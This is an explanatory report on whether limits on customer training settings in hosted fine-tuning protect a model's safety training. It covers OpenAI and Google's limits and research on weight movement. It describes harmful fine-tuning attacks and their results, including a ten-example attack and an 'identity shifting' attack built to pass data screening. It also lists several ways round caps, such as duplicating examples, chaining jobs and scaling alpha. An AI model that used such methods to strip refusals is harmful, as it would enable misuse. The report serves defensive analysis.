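# Limiting customer control of learning rate, epochs and adapter settings in hosted fine-tuning

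## What does a customer set in a fine-tuning job, and what could go wrong?

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that already works. A company that wants a model to write in its house style, or to sort support tickets into queues, collects examples of good answers and trains the model until its outputs resemble them. In hosted fine-tuning, the company sends its examples to a provider, which uses them to train one of its own models on its own machines and gives the company access to the result. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists OpenAI and Mistral among the providers.

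Providers normally train a model to refuse dangerous requests before customers fine-tune it. Fine-tuning can weaken this tendency to refuse. One possible response is to limit what the customer can adjust.

OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a typical procedure, although OpenAI has closed the platform to new users and is winding it down. The customer uploads a file of at least 10 example conversations, chooses a model to train and starts the job, which takes minutes or hours. The customer then receives a model ID and can send requests to the trained model as to any other. Each example contains a user's message and the answer the customer wants. It may also contain a system prompt, which gives standing instructions before the user's message, such as "You are a helpful assistant". When submitting the file, the customer may also set some hyperparameters, which are numbers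 fixed before training starts that control how it runs.

### What one training step does

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts.

A training step begins with a few examples from the customer's file. The software runs them through the model and records the probability the model gave each token of the customer's answer. It then computes the loss, which for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A token given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Usually only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), for instance, averages the loss over those tokens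 and gives the system prompt and the user's message a weight of zero.

The software then works backwards through the model to find, for every weight, which direction would lower the loss and how steeply. This is the gradient. In the simplest method each weight then moves a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Language-model training commonly uses Adam, a refinement of this rule that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent history. In both, the learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, a guide from Thinking Machines, an AI company that runs a hosted training service, ranks the learning rate as generally the most important setting. Some providers do not let customers set the rate directly. In OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the technical reference for the same platform, the customer sets a multiplier,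 so 2 means twice the base rate.

Batch size is the number of examples the software averages over to compute each step. With a batch of one, each step reflects the quirks of a single example. A larger batch reduces the effect of those quirks and means fewer steps per pass through the file, because each step uses more examples.

An epoch is one full pass through the file. The number of training steps, each of them one update of the weights, follows from the other quantities:

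steps = epochs × (examples ÷ batch size), rounded up within each epoch

A job with 100 examples, a batch size of 8 and three epochs takes 39 steps, because each epoch needs 13 batches, the last of them half full. Tian and colleagues trained on 300 examples for two epochs at a batch size of 1, which takes 600 steps.

Capping one of these quantities does not by itself limit the length of training. If a provider allows at most three epochs but does not limit the size of the training file, a customer can include every example five times and train the model on each one fifteen times.

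### Training an adapter instead of the whole model

Full fine-tuning may change every weight of the model, so a provider with thousands of customers has to keep a separate copy of a very large model for each one. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small pair of matrices, called an adapter, to add to them. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the file stored for each customer from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes in one configuration. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* lists another advantage for hosting, which is that one server can hold many customers' adapters in memory and answer requests for all of them at once.

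Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, the weight matrices. For one such matrix W, LoRA uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are the two trained matrices, r is the rank, and α is a scaling constant. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then A is r × 4,096, B is 4,096 × r, and BA has the same shape as W. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model begins the job exactly as the provider made it.

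The full matrix holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, A holds 8 × 4,096 and B holds 4,096 × 8, for a total of 65,536, or one number for every 256 in the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same dimensions to illustrate the method. Doubling the rank doubles the size of A and B. Even at rank 1, adapting a whole 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama involves training about 3 million numbers, by Thinking Machines' count.

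Rank limits the form of the change to W but not its size, so even a rank-1 adapter can change W by a large amount. At rank 1, every row of the change is a multiple of the same row, and each additional rank allows one more independent pattern.

How much fine-tuning changes the model depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the adapter's scaling factor, α. Hu and colleagues note that under Adam, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. Thinking Machines more precisely relate the size of the first updates to the product of α, the learning rate for matrix B and the scale of matrix A's starting values. Halving the learning rate and doubling α therefore leaves early training unchanged, so a cap on the learning rate does little unless the provider also caps α. LoRA and full fine-tuning also need different caps, since Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate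 for LoRA is about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning.

Another choice is which matrices get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which relate tokens to one another. Tian and colleagues also adapted the layers that process each token separately.

### Safety training and how researchers measure its loss

In safety training, a provider teaches a model not to help with malware, fraud and other things its usage policy forbids. Huang and colleagues describe two common techniques. The provider can train the model on harmful questions paired with safe answers, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers the model towards answers people prefer. Both techniques change the model's weights by gradient steps, as the customer's fine-tuning job later does. According to the survey, providers do not usually repeat safety training after each job,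 because doing so for every customer would cost too much and might spoil the skill the customer paid for.

For years, developers trained models to refuse harmful requests. Some newer training methods instead score the content of the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes one such method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. It penalises unsafe output according to its severity and rewards helpfulness within that constraint, so the model may give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details.

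Researchers measure how much safety a fine-tuned model has lost by sending it harmful test requests that were not in the training file and counting how many it fulfils. The share it fulfils is called the attack success rate. Counting methods differ enough between papers to make comparisons of their rates unreliable.

For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. They gave GPT-4 each request, the model's answer and the relevant policy, and GPT-4 scored the answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that score 5. Tian and colleagues also use a judging model and a five-point scale, but they count an attack as successful at 3 or above. An answer that contains some forbidden content but doesn't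 fully do what the user asked would score 4, which would raise Tian's figure but not Qi's.

Keyword matching is cheaper. The researcher lists phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry", and counts every answer without one as a success for the attacker. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a fine-tuned model was asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, and wrote one concluding that the evidence shows no such link. The keyword method flagged the article because it contained no refusal phrase, while the judge gave it a 1. Keyword matching can also miss a harmful answer if it opens with an apology. In one of Qi and colleagues' test conditions, keywords flagged 11.2% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo before any fine-tuning, while the judge gave the top score to 5.5%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a far wider gap for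 attacks that put the request in a language with little training data, with a mean success rate of 96.0% by keywords and 2.7% by a judging model.

Safety scores can mislead in research on training settings because extreme settings can leave a model producing gibberish. If researchers detect refusals with a keyword list, they will count gibberish as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. Tian and colleagues count unusable answers as failed attacks, which is more sensible but makes a ruined model look safe. A safety score therefore means little without a measure of utility, which is how well the model does the customer's task or general tasks.

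### Accident and attack

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training without anyone intending it. Qi and colleagues imagine a customer who fine-tunes a model as a study aid for high school students and, trusting the provider's safety training, takes no precautions. If the job has damaged that training, the customer may not find out until the model gives a student a harmful answer. The data in such a case may be entirely ordinary, and training on ordinary data with no intent to weaken safety is called benign fine-tuning. Or the data may include some harmful material, for example because the customer collected real conversations and did not filter them. Huang and colleagues think this kind of accidental contamination is more common than deliberate attack.

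In deliberate harmful fine-tuning, an attacker trains the model on data chosen to make it comply with harmful requests. The obvious motive is to get a capable model that no longer refuses. Huang and colleagues add that a customer might also want to get the provider into legal trouble, since the harmful answers would come from the provider's own server. The provider cannot infer the motive from the file. In the setting studied in *Antibody* (2026), a paper on defences, the user may include harmful examples intentionally or unintentionally, and the provider faces the same mixture in both cases.

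A threat model describes what an attacker can and cannot do. In the threat model relevant to limits on settings, the attacker is a customer who writes the training data, chooses values for whatever settings the provider has opened, and then sends requests to the tuned model. The customer never sees the weights, before or after training. As in *Surgery* (2026), another study of defences, the tuned model stays on the provider's infrastructure and the customer reaches it through an API, an interface for sending requests from a program. This threat model excludes people who download a model with public weights, because they run the training themselves and no provider can limit their settings.

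Much of the research gives the attacker less control than this. Tian and colleagues leave all of the optimisation to the provider, and Qi and colleagues assume the attacker uses the provider's default algorithm. Real customers may have more control. The threat model does not limit them to one job, so they can test a tuned model, change something and try again. OpenAI also accepts a previously fine-tuned model as the starting point for a new job, so capping the length of each job does not cap the total amount of training.

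A limit on settings affects the two kinds of customer differently. An honest customer brings whatever data the task requires and chooses settings to suit the task, often the defaults. If some settings needlessly raise the model's harmfulness rate after training, prohibiting them protects this customer, who has no reason to look for a way around the limit.

The attacker looks for the highest value of H over all data D and all settings s in P. Removing settings from P cannot raise that maximum, but it may not lower it if another permitted setting works as well or slightly different data makes up for the loss. A handful of examples can be enough to undo safety training, and limits on settings do not restrict the data, apart from caps on dataset size and rules about system prompts. The risk from honest customers therefore depends on how much damage ordinary data does at the settings people use,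 while the risk from attackers depends on how strong an attack remains once the provider has imposed every limit it is willing to impose.

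## Which settings do hosted services let customers change today?

Customers who fine-tune OpenAI's or Google's own models can choose the number of epochs and scale the learning rate. OpenAI also lets them choose the batch size, and Google lets them choose the size of the adapter. Companies that host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often give customers much more control, and some let customers write the training program themselves.

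### Hard limits, defaults and multipliers

A hard limit is a value beyond which the service refuses to run the job, and only hard limits constrain an attacker. OpenAI, for example, accepts 1 to 50 epochs.

A default is the value the service uses when the customer leaves a setting blank. In a sample job in OpenAI's guide, the customer specifies no settings and the service picks 10 epochs, a batch size of 1 and a learning-rate multiplier of 1. With 10 examples, the smallest file OpenAI accepts, that comes to 100 steps. Defaults matter a great deal for accidental loss of safety because both OpenAI and Google advise customers to run their first job without changing any settings, but an attacker can override the defaults.

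A multiplier such as OpenAI's scales a base learning rate that the provider has chosen and may keep hidden. pub.dev's *CreateFineTune class*, which documents a third-party library for an older OpenAI service, describes one such base. It was the learning rate OpenAI had used in pretraining, the original training on a huge body of text, and the default multiplier was 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the batch size. A hidden base lets the provider lower everyone's learning rate without changing the interface. But the rate still has no cap unless the multiplier has a maximum, and OpenAI's current reference requires only that the multiplier be above 0.

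According to *REST Resource*, the reference for Google Cloud's tuning API, customers who tune Google's own models can adjust the learning rate through a multiplier. They can set the learning rate and batch size directly only when they tune open-source models.

### What OpenAI and Google allow

The table below covers supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind in which the customer supplies example answers. The OpenAI entries are as of November 2026, and most of the Google entries are as of December 2025. Google's adapter and dataset limits apply to the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models. Google has since opened tuning for newer models, whose limits may differ.

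| Setting | OpenAI | Google Cloud (Gemini models) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Multiplier above 0, no stated maximum | Multiplier, default 1, no stated maximum |
| Epochs | 1 to 50 | Open, no stated maximum |
| Batch size | 1 to 256 | Not open to customers |
| Adapter size | Not open to customers | 1, 2, 4 or 8, and also 16 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite |
| Fewest examples | 10 | 100 recommended |
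| Most examples | No stated maximum | 10 million text examples, in a file of up to 1 GB |
| System prompts in training examples | Customer writes them | Customer writes them |

The hard limits are loose. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* suggests adding or removing one or two epochs if the first result is disappointing, but the service accepts 50. A customer with 1,000 examples who chooses 50 epochs gets 50,000 training steps at a batch size of 1, or 200 at a batch size of 256.

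Google's limit on examples is even looser. Ten million examples in a 1 GB file leaves about 100 bytes for each, barely a sentence after formatting, so most customers would reach the file-size limit first. Neither limit prevents an attack that needs only a handful of examples. Minimums don't help much either. Google Cloud required at least 16 examples in a 2024 version of *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* and now recommends starting with 100, but an attacker with ten harmful examples can reach either number by adding harmless examples or copies.

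Adapter size is the only setting that Google clearly restricts more than the software requires. The API lists sizes up to 32, but each Gemini model in the table allows a maximum of 8 or 16. Google says only that adapter size influences how many parameters the job trains, but the permitted values look like LoRA ranks.

Customers also have some control through the training file, which limits on hyperparameters do not restrict. OpenAI and Google both let customers put their own system prompts in the training examples. OpenAI recommends including in every example the instructions that worked best before fine-tuning. *Text tuning*, a copy of Google's instructions, includes a sample in which the system prompt tells the model that it is a pirate dog named Captain Barktholomew. OpenAI also lets customers give each of the model's messages in an example a weight of 1, so that training tries to imitate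 it, or 0, so that it is used only as context.

Google, like OpenAI, lets customers train an already tuned model further, which Google Cloud calls continuous tuning. Its quota on tuning jobs limits only how many can run at once. Both companies also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from partway through training. OpenAI saves one at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three, so a customer who runs a single three-epoch job can test the copy from each epoch and use whichever suits best.

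In direct preference optimisation (DPO), another training method, the customer supplies pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and the model learns to favour the preferred kind. OpenAI lets customers change the same three settings for DPO as for supervised fine-tuning, plus beta, which sets how heavily training penalises the model for departing from a reference model, normally its own starting version. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, follows the same scheme. Azure's *Create a fine-tuning job* lists beta, batch size and a learning-rate multiplier for DPO, and the service chooses the values by default. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* gives adapter sizes from 1 to 16 and the same limit of 10 million text examples.

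### OpenAI's settings from 2023 to 2027

OpenAI has both widened and narrowed customers' choices. Its older fine-tuning service let customers set a learning-rate multiplier and other settings, but the company removed most of these options when it launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. On OpenAI's developer forum, mcconnell340 reported in *openai.FineTuningJob.create() hyperparameters* that the new service rejected a batch size of 128 with an error message. Another member, replying to krkothan in *Unable to configure hyper params using FineTuningJob() API in Fine Tuning*, confirmed that at launch customers could set only the number of epochs. Qi and colleagues used this service to test their attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo that year.

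OpenAI soon let customers change more settings, though the exact date is unclear. In *Hyperparameters documentations*, a forum thread from the month before the older service shut down, a reply already lists both batch size and epochs for its replacement. In April 2024 the company let customers adjust the available settings from its web dashboard, which had previously required writing code. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) presents this as giving developers more control. By then thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through the service.

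The same announcement introduced assisted fine-tuning, in which a customer worked with OpenAI's technical staff and could use hyperparameters and adapter methods that the self-serve product did not offer. SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone company, spent several weeks fine-tuning GPT-4 with OpenAI in this way. OpenAI offered the programme as a way to improve performance. For a company worried about misuse, it would also be an obvious compromise to give more settings to customers whose work its staff can see.

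OpenAI is now closing the self-serve service altogether. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives three dates:

- On 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to start one.
- On 2 July 2026, so did organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose it too.

Customers can keep using the models they have already trained until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. The company plans to retire fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October 2026. Its notices give no reason for the decision. One customer who posted OpenAI's email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that the company wanted to save money.

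Closing the service prevents new attacks through it more completely than any limit on settings could. But the closure is weak evidence of an industry trend, because Google is expanding its fine-tuning service. Google made supervised fine-tuning, continuous tuning and checkpoints generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

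### Services where the customer writes the training loop

A training loop is the program that repeats the training step. In the services described so far, the provider writes this program and the customer sets a few numbers. With Tinker, Thinking Machines' hosted training service, the customer writes the program.

Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (15 October 2026) describes four functions that the customer's program can call. One runs examples through the model and computes the gradients, another updates the weights, a third generates text from the model, and a fourth saves the state of the training. Thinking Machines runs the hardware, and the customer's code determines the data, the loss and any rewards.

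Under this arrangement, epochs and batch size are set in the customer's program rather than in the service. The program can send the same example a thousand times or average over any number of examples before requesting an update. The customer can also replace the usual loss, for example with a reward for every answer that does not contain a refusal. A provider that wanted to limit training would have to do so at the functions the program calls, for example by counting weight updates, and it would know much less about what those updates were for.

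Together AI, another hosting company, sells both kinds of service. *Together Post-Training* advertises one in which customers write the training loop, and the company also runs managed jobs like OpenAI's. The managed jobs include full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, and Together AI sets batch sizes and maximum example lengths for each model, as listed in *Supported models*. Google Cloud's service for open-source models falls somewhere between the two. Customers can start from weights they have uploaded, and the service writes the results to a storage location they name.

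These services mostly train open-weight models. An attacker who ran into a limit on Tinker could download the same model and train it elsewhere, so the case for limiting settings is much weaker here than for Gemini, whose weights Google does not release. But Tinker's models range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and few individuals own the hardware to train the largest. A limit could still make attacks on those models more expensive, even if it could not prevent them.

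### The reasons providers give

OpenAI and Google both discuss training settings in terms of quality in their fine-tuning documentation, and neither gives safety as a reason for limiting them. OpenAI chooses defaults based on dataset size and tells customers to raise the learning-rate multiplier if the model does not seem to be converging, meaning that its loss is not settling down. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends the values that gave the best output in Google's benchmarks and warns against large adapters because they need more data and longer training.

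The limits themselves also look like product decisions. For example, OpenAI requires beta in DPO to be greater than 0 and no more than 2. A high beta holds the model closer to the reference model, so someone worried about safety training would want a higher minimum. Similarly, OpenAI limits the batch size to a maximum of 256 but allows it to go down to 1, which gives the most training steps for a given file.

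OpenAI has put its safety effort into the training data and the finished model. When it launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, it screened customers' training files with its moderation software and a second system based on GPT-4, as described in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*. The stated aim was to preserve the model's safety features. A limit on settings would have the same aim, but the post's safety section relies on screening the data. OpenAI now also tests each model after training in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illicit acts. If too many of the model's answers fail in any category, the company blocks the customer from deploying it.

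Unlike limits on settings, this check measures the damage directly, whatever combination of data and settings caused it. It also catches accidental damage. OpenAI tells the customer which categories the model failed, so an honest customer can add better examples and train again, but an attacker can also use the list to adjust the next attempt.

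## Why should training settings affect safety at all?

Limits on training settings might protect a model's safety training, although OpenAI and Google do not present their limits as safety measures. Safety training adjusts a model's weights so that it refuses harmful requests, and every step of a customer's fine-tuning job changes those weights again. Researchers disagree about which changes weaken the safety training. Some emphasise how far the weights move, which depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps, while others emphasise the direction, which depends mostly on the data.

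### The safety basin

A model with 7 billion weights can be pictured as a point in a space with 7 billion dimensions, and fine-tuning moves that point. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how far it can move before safety fails. They shifted four open-weight chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, in small steps along random directions and sent the model 80 harmful requests at each step.

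The models refused about as reliably as before when their weights stayed close to the original, but refusals dropped sharply past a certain distance. Peng and colleagues call the region where models still refuse reliably the safety basin. General ability, measured with questions about mathematics, history and policy, was highest at the original weights and declined gradually with distance, so a model just outside the basin can be unsafe and still capable. Keyword matching could have counted gibberish as compliance, but the researchers found that the models still wrote fluently where the attack success rate was high.

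They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples for five epochs. Its attack success rate on 520 requests rose from 0.2% to 95.4%, and each epoch moved the model further from its starting point until it was outside the basin. When they added 100 examples of safe behaviour to the same harmful data, the model stayed inside the basin and the rate stayed at 0.2%. This second job ran for ten epochs on twice as many examples, so the model processed four times as many in total, and the amount of training alone cannot explain why the first job did more damage.

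### How far can a job move the weights?

With the Adam optimiser, the settings put a rough ceiling on movement. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, m, and a running average of their squares, v. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the update is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m/√v

Suppose the gradient for some weight stays close to a value g. Then m is about g and √v is about the size of g, so the ratio is about 1 or −1. The weight moves by one learning rate per step, whether g is large or small. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m shrinks towards zero but v does not, and the weight makes less progress. This gives an approximate bound:

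movement of any one weight ≤ learning rate × steps

With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 600 steps, for example, each weight can move by at most about 0.006. The bound is rough because a large gradient after a run of small ones can move a weight by several learning rates in one step. It is useful to a provider because it hardly depends on the data. In the simplest form of gradient descent, a customer could move the weights further by using examples that produce larger gradients, but Adam's division by √v mostly cancels that effect.

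For LoRA, the bound applies to the numbers in the adapter's two matrices, A and B. Each entry of the change to the full matrix, (α/r)BA, is α/r times a sum of r products, so it cannot exceed α times the largest entry of B times the largest entry of A. B starts at zero and A starts at random values, the largest of which we can call a. Therefore, again roughly,

change in any one full weight ≤ α × (learning rate × steps) × (a + learning rate × steps)

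Early in a job, this limit grows in proportion to the number of steps. In a very long job it grows with the square.

### Does damage rise with distance?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, made two measurements that support the distance explanation. They added normally distributed random noise to a model's weights. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the model's safety had disappeared, while its score for following ordinary instructions was still declining slowly. They also compared fine-tuned models with their originals and found that those whose weights had moved further tended to have higher attack success rates. This could explain why, when they fine-tuned on harmless data, gentler settings lowered the attack success rate from about 16% to about 5%.

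The correlation does not show that moving the weights further causes the damage, because a longer or more aggressive job also teaches the model more of whatever is in the data. Kim and colleagues tested this more directly by adding a penalty for large weight changes. On Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 everyday instructions with answers, the penalty lowered the attack success rate only from 15.96% to 14.42%. On Alpaca, a similar but larger set, the rate stayed at 18.46%. The penalty might have been too weak to keep the weights close to their original values, but it was strong enough to interfere with learning, since the utility score fell on both datasets.

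The noise test is also a poor guide to how much training is safe. At Kim and colleagues' usual learning rate of 0.00002, the bound allows every weight to move by 0.004 after only 200 steps. Staying below 200 steps would not guarantee safety either, because training does not change weights at random, and directed changes could do more harm than noise of the same size.

### Small movements in a harmful direction

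In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared how far a model's weights could move in different directions before the model became unsafe. They calculated what they call the alignment direction by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version, and found a harmful direction by fine-tuning on harmful examples. Llama 2 could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the harmful one. The ratio was 44 for Alibaba's Qwen 2 and 67 for Google's Gemma 2. So there is a range of weight changes that leaves a model safe, but it is very narrow in the directions an attacker would take.

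An experiment by Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, is harder to reconcile with a simple rule that models become less safe as their weights move farther from the originals. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on 500 harmful examples and penalised distance from the original, safe weights. After 60 steps the weights were 0.90 away from the originals, and a classifier judged 8% of the model's answers to harmful requests to be harmful. After 600 steps the weights had kept changing but were 0.88 away, and the harmful share had risen to 73%. In a comparison job with 500 harmless examples and no penalty, the weights moved more than 2 away.

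Random noise has to move the weights much further to do similar damage. In a model with 7 billion weights, noise with σ = 0.004 moves them a straight-line distance of 0.004 × √7,000,000,000, or about 335, which is several hundred times the distance at which Lu and colleagues' model had lost its safety. The two experiments used different set-ups, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but a gap this large is hard to explain if distance is all that matters.

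A cap on steps is still useful despite the sideways movement. Learning rate × steps limits the length of the path, which can be longer than the distance from the start, just as a person who walks around a lake may finish close to where they began. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, a cap of 60 steps would have stopped the job when 8% of answers were harmful. The attacker could then raise the learning rate, if the provider allowed it, or find examples that do more damage per step.

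Blocking one harmful direction would not stop fine-tuning from undoing safety training, because there are evidently many such directions. To test whether they are rare, Lu and colleagues trained eight rank-1 adapters in which matrix A kept its random starting values and only B could change. Each choice of A confined the training to a different random slice of the space. The harmful share rose above 65% in all eight, and their weight changes were almost perpendicular to one another. This does not mean that a step in a random direction is likely to be harmful, because B still contains thousands of numbers for each weight matrix, which gave the optimiser plenty of room to search within each slice.

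### Why does harmless data move a model in a harmful direction?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found that an honest customer's data can push a model's weights towards harmful behaviour, as an attacker's data is designed to do. They trained a model on 3,000 harmful examples and subtracted the original weights to get a "danger direction". Then they fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and tracked how far it moved along that direction.

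As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 examples from Dolly, the movement rose steadily from 0 to 6, while a safety score based on a separate judging model fell only from about 5 to 4, where higher is safer. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. This slow decline followed by sudden collapse is what one would expect of a model approaching the edge of a basin. It appeared in five of the six combinations of model and dataset tested. The exception was Llama 3.1 on Alpaca, where safety declined more evenly.

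Their results also show how loose the movement bound is. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on between 3,000 and 50,000 Alpaca examples for ten epochs with a batch size of 8, which took 3,750 steps for the smallest dataset and 62,500 for the largest. Nearly 17 times as many steps produced only one and a half times as much movement in the danger direction, from about 8 to 12. But that extra movement was enough to lower the final safety score from 3.8 to −0.3.

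The danger direction comes from training on questions and answers, so part of it may reflect fine-tuning in general rather than anything harmful. Wang and colleagues have better evidence from another experiment. They scored each harmless example by the direction of the weight change it would cause, ignoring the size of the change, with higher scores for changes towards danger and lower scores for changes towards safety. They then trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, using the same settings for each group. Attacks succeeded 71% of the time against the model trained on the highest-scoring group and 3% of the time against the one trained on the lowest-scoring group. When the researchers included the size of each change in the score, the gap between the top and bottom groups shrank from 69 percentage points to 13.

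Kim and colleagues saw a similar contrast between two whole datasets, neither of which was meant to weaken safety. A model trained on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another public collection of instructions, had an attack success rate of 0%, compared with 16% for the model trained on Dolly, which has nearly the same number of examples.

These experiments don't explain how ordinary training could affect safety if safety depends on a small number of sensitive directions, which training should almost always miss. If there were 1,000 such directions among 8 billion, a random step would have, on average, only one eight-millionth of its squared length in them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training misses these directions at first and then curves towards them.

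Their argument treats training as a smooth path. Let g be the gradient of the customer's loss at the start, and let H be the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a training time t, which in simple gradient descent is the learning rate times the number of steps, the weights have moved by approximately

−t g + (t²/2) H g

The first term moves the model in a straight line away from the start, and the second bends that path. Even when g has no component in the sensitive directions, Hg may have one, in which case movement in those directions grows with t². Near a model that is already well trained for safety, the loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, as height does near the bottom of a bowl. Early damage in that case grows with t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

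Some data pushes a model's weights in a sensitive direction from the first step, as one would expect of harmful examples. The movement then grows in proportion to training time and the damage grows with the square of that time, so doubling the training time quadruples the damage.

The evidence for this explanation of sudden collapse is thin. The mathematics describes the early part of training with simple gradient descent, not Adam. Measuring the bend itself would take too much computation in a large model, so Springer and colleagues instead measured how much the finished weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions, for seven datasets and two small models. With full fine-tuning, the overlap was larger for most of the datasets that damaged safety. With LoRA, they found no clear relationship. Their overlap measure also quadruples if the weight change doubles in size without changing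 direction, so it cannot separate the effect of direction from the effect of size.

### What this means for limits on settings

If safety depended only on how far fine-tuning moved the weights, caps would work against attackers as well as accidents. A provider could find the edge of its model's safety basin and limit the learning rate, the number of steps and α so that no job could reach it, whatever the customer put in the training file. The provider would have to measure distance from its own original weights, not from the start of each job, or customers could leave the basin through several short jobs.

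Lu and colleagues' results suggest it is unrealistic to expect a distance limit to block harmful jobs while allowing harmless ones. Their harmful job undid the model's safety after moving it less than half as far as their harmless job did, so a limit tight enough to stop the harmful job would have stopped the harmless one too. If the direction of movement matters rather than the distance, caps can only slow the loss of safety.

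The most plausible reading of the evidence combines the two explanations, with a basin whose width depends on the direction in which training moves the model. Slower training would then help an honest customer considerably, because their data moves the model towards the edge gradually and the job may finish before the model gets there. When Wang and colleagues trained on their riskiest group of harmless examples at a fifth of the usual learning rate, the attack success rate was 14% instead of 71%. If Springer and colleagues are right, halving the learning rate or the number of steps would reduce early damage from unrelated data to a sixteenth, but damage from data that attacks safety directly only to a quarter.

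Slowing down is worth less against an attacker, who can make up for the lost training with more damaging examples.

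## Does capping epochs, steps or dataset size stop an attack?

A cap on training length or dataset size stops only attacks that need more than the cap allows, and some need very little. In 2023 Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, after which it fully complied with almost nine in ten harmful requests. Training Llama 2 on ten examples for five steps had a weaker but still large effect. Caps work better against attackers whose data is less directly harmful. They may also protect honest customers from some loss of safety, although studies disagree about whether longer training on ordinary data makes a model less safe.

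### Two attacks with ten examples

When Qi and colleagues ran their attacks, the number of epochs was the only setting OpenAI let customers change on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also attacked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, running full fine-tuning themselves with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 10.

In the more obvious attack, every training example was a harmful request with a harmful answer. The researchers took 10, 50 or 100 of these from a dataset of red-teaming conversations, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. None overlapped with the 330 test requests. Five epochs on ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Using more examples made little difference, with rates of 87.0% for 50 and 91.8% for 100. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to about 80% with 50 or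 100. The tuned models could still do ordinary tasks, so these rates don't come from models producing gibberish.

Qi and colleagues then varied the number of epochs for the 100-example version and found it made little difference. A tighter epoch cap would have given OpenAI almost no protection against that file.

They designed the other attack, which they call identity shifting, to get past a provider that screens training data. It uses ten handwritten examples with no harmful content. In five of them the model describes itself as an absolutely obedient agent. In the other five it promises to obey and then carries out a harmless request, such as explaining gravity. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten. This attack depended heavily on the number of epochs, at least on GPT-3.5 Turbo:

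| Epochs on the ten identity-shifting examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate | Llama 2, harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 54.2% |
| 5 | 49.1% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 87.3% | 68.2% |

A cap of three epochs would have blocked most of the identity-shifting attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, probably because its examples affect refusals only indirectly. They teach the model a persona and an opening phrase, and they undo refusals only once those habits are strong enough to carry over to requests that look nothing like the training data. This takes more repetition than training on explicitly harmful examples, because a safety-trained model gives harmful answers a very low probability. Explicitly harmful examples therefore have a high loss, and training to lower that loss teaches the model to comply with the kind of request it used to refuse.

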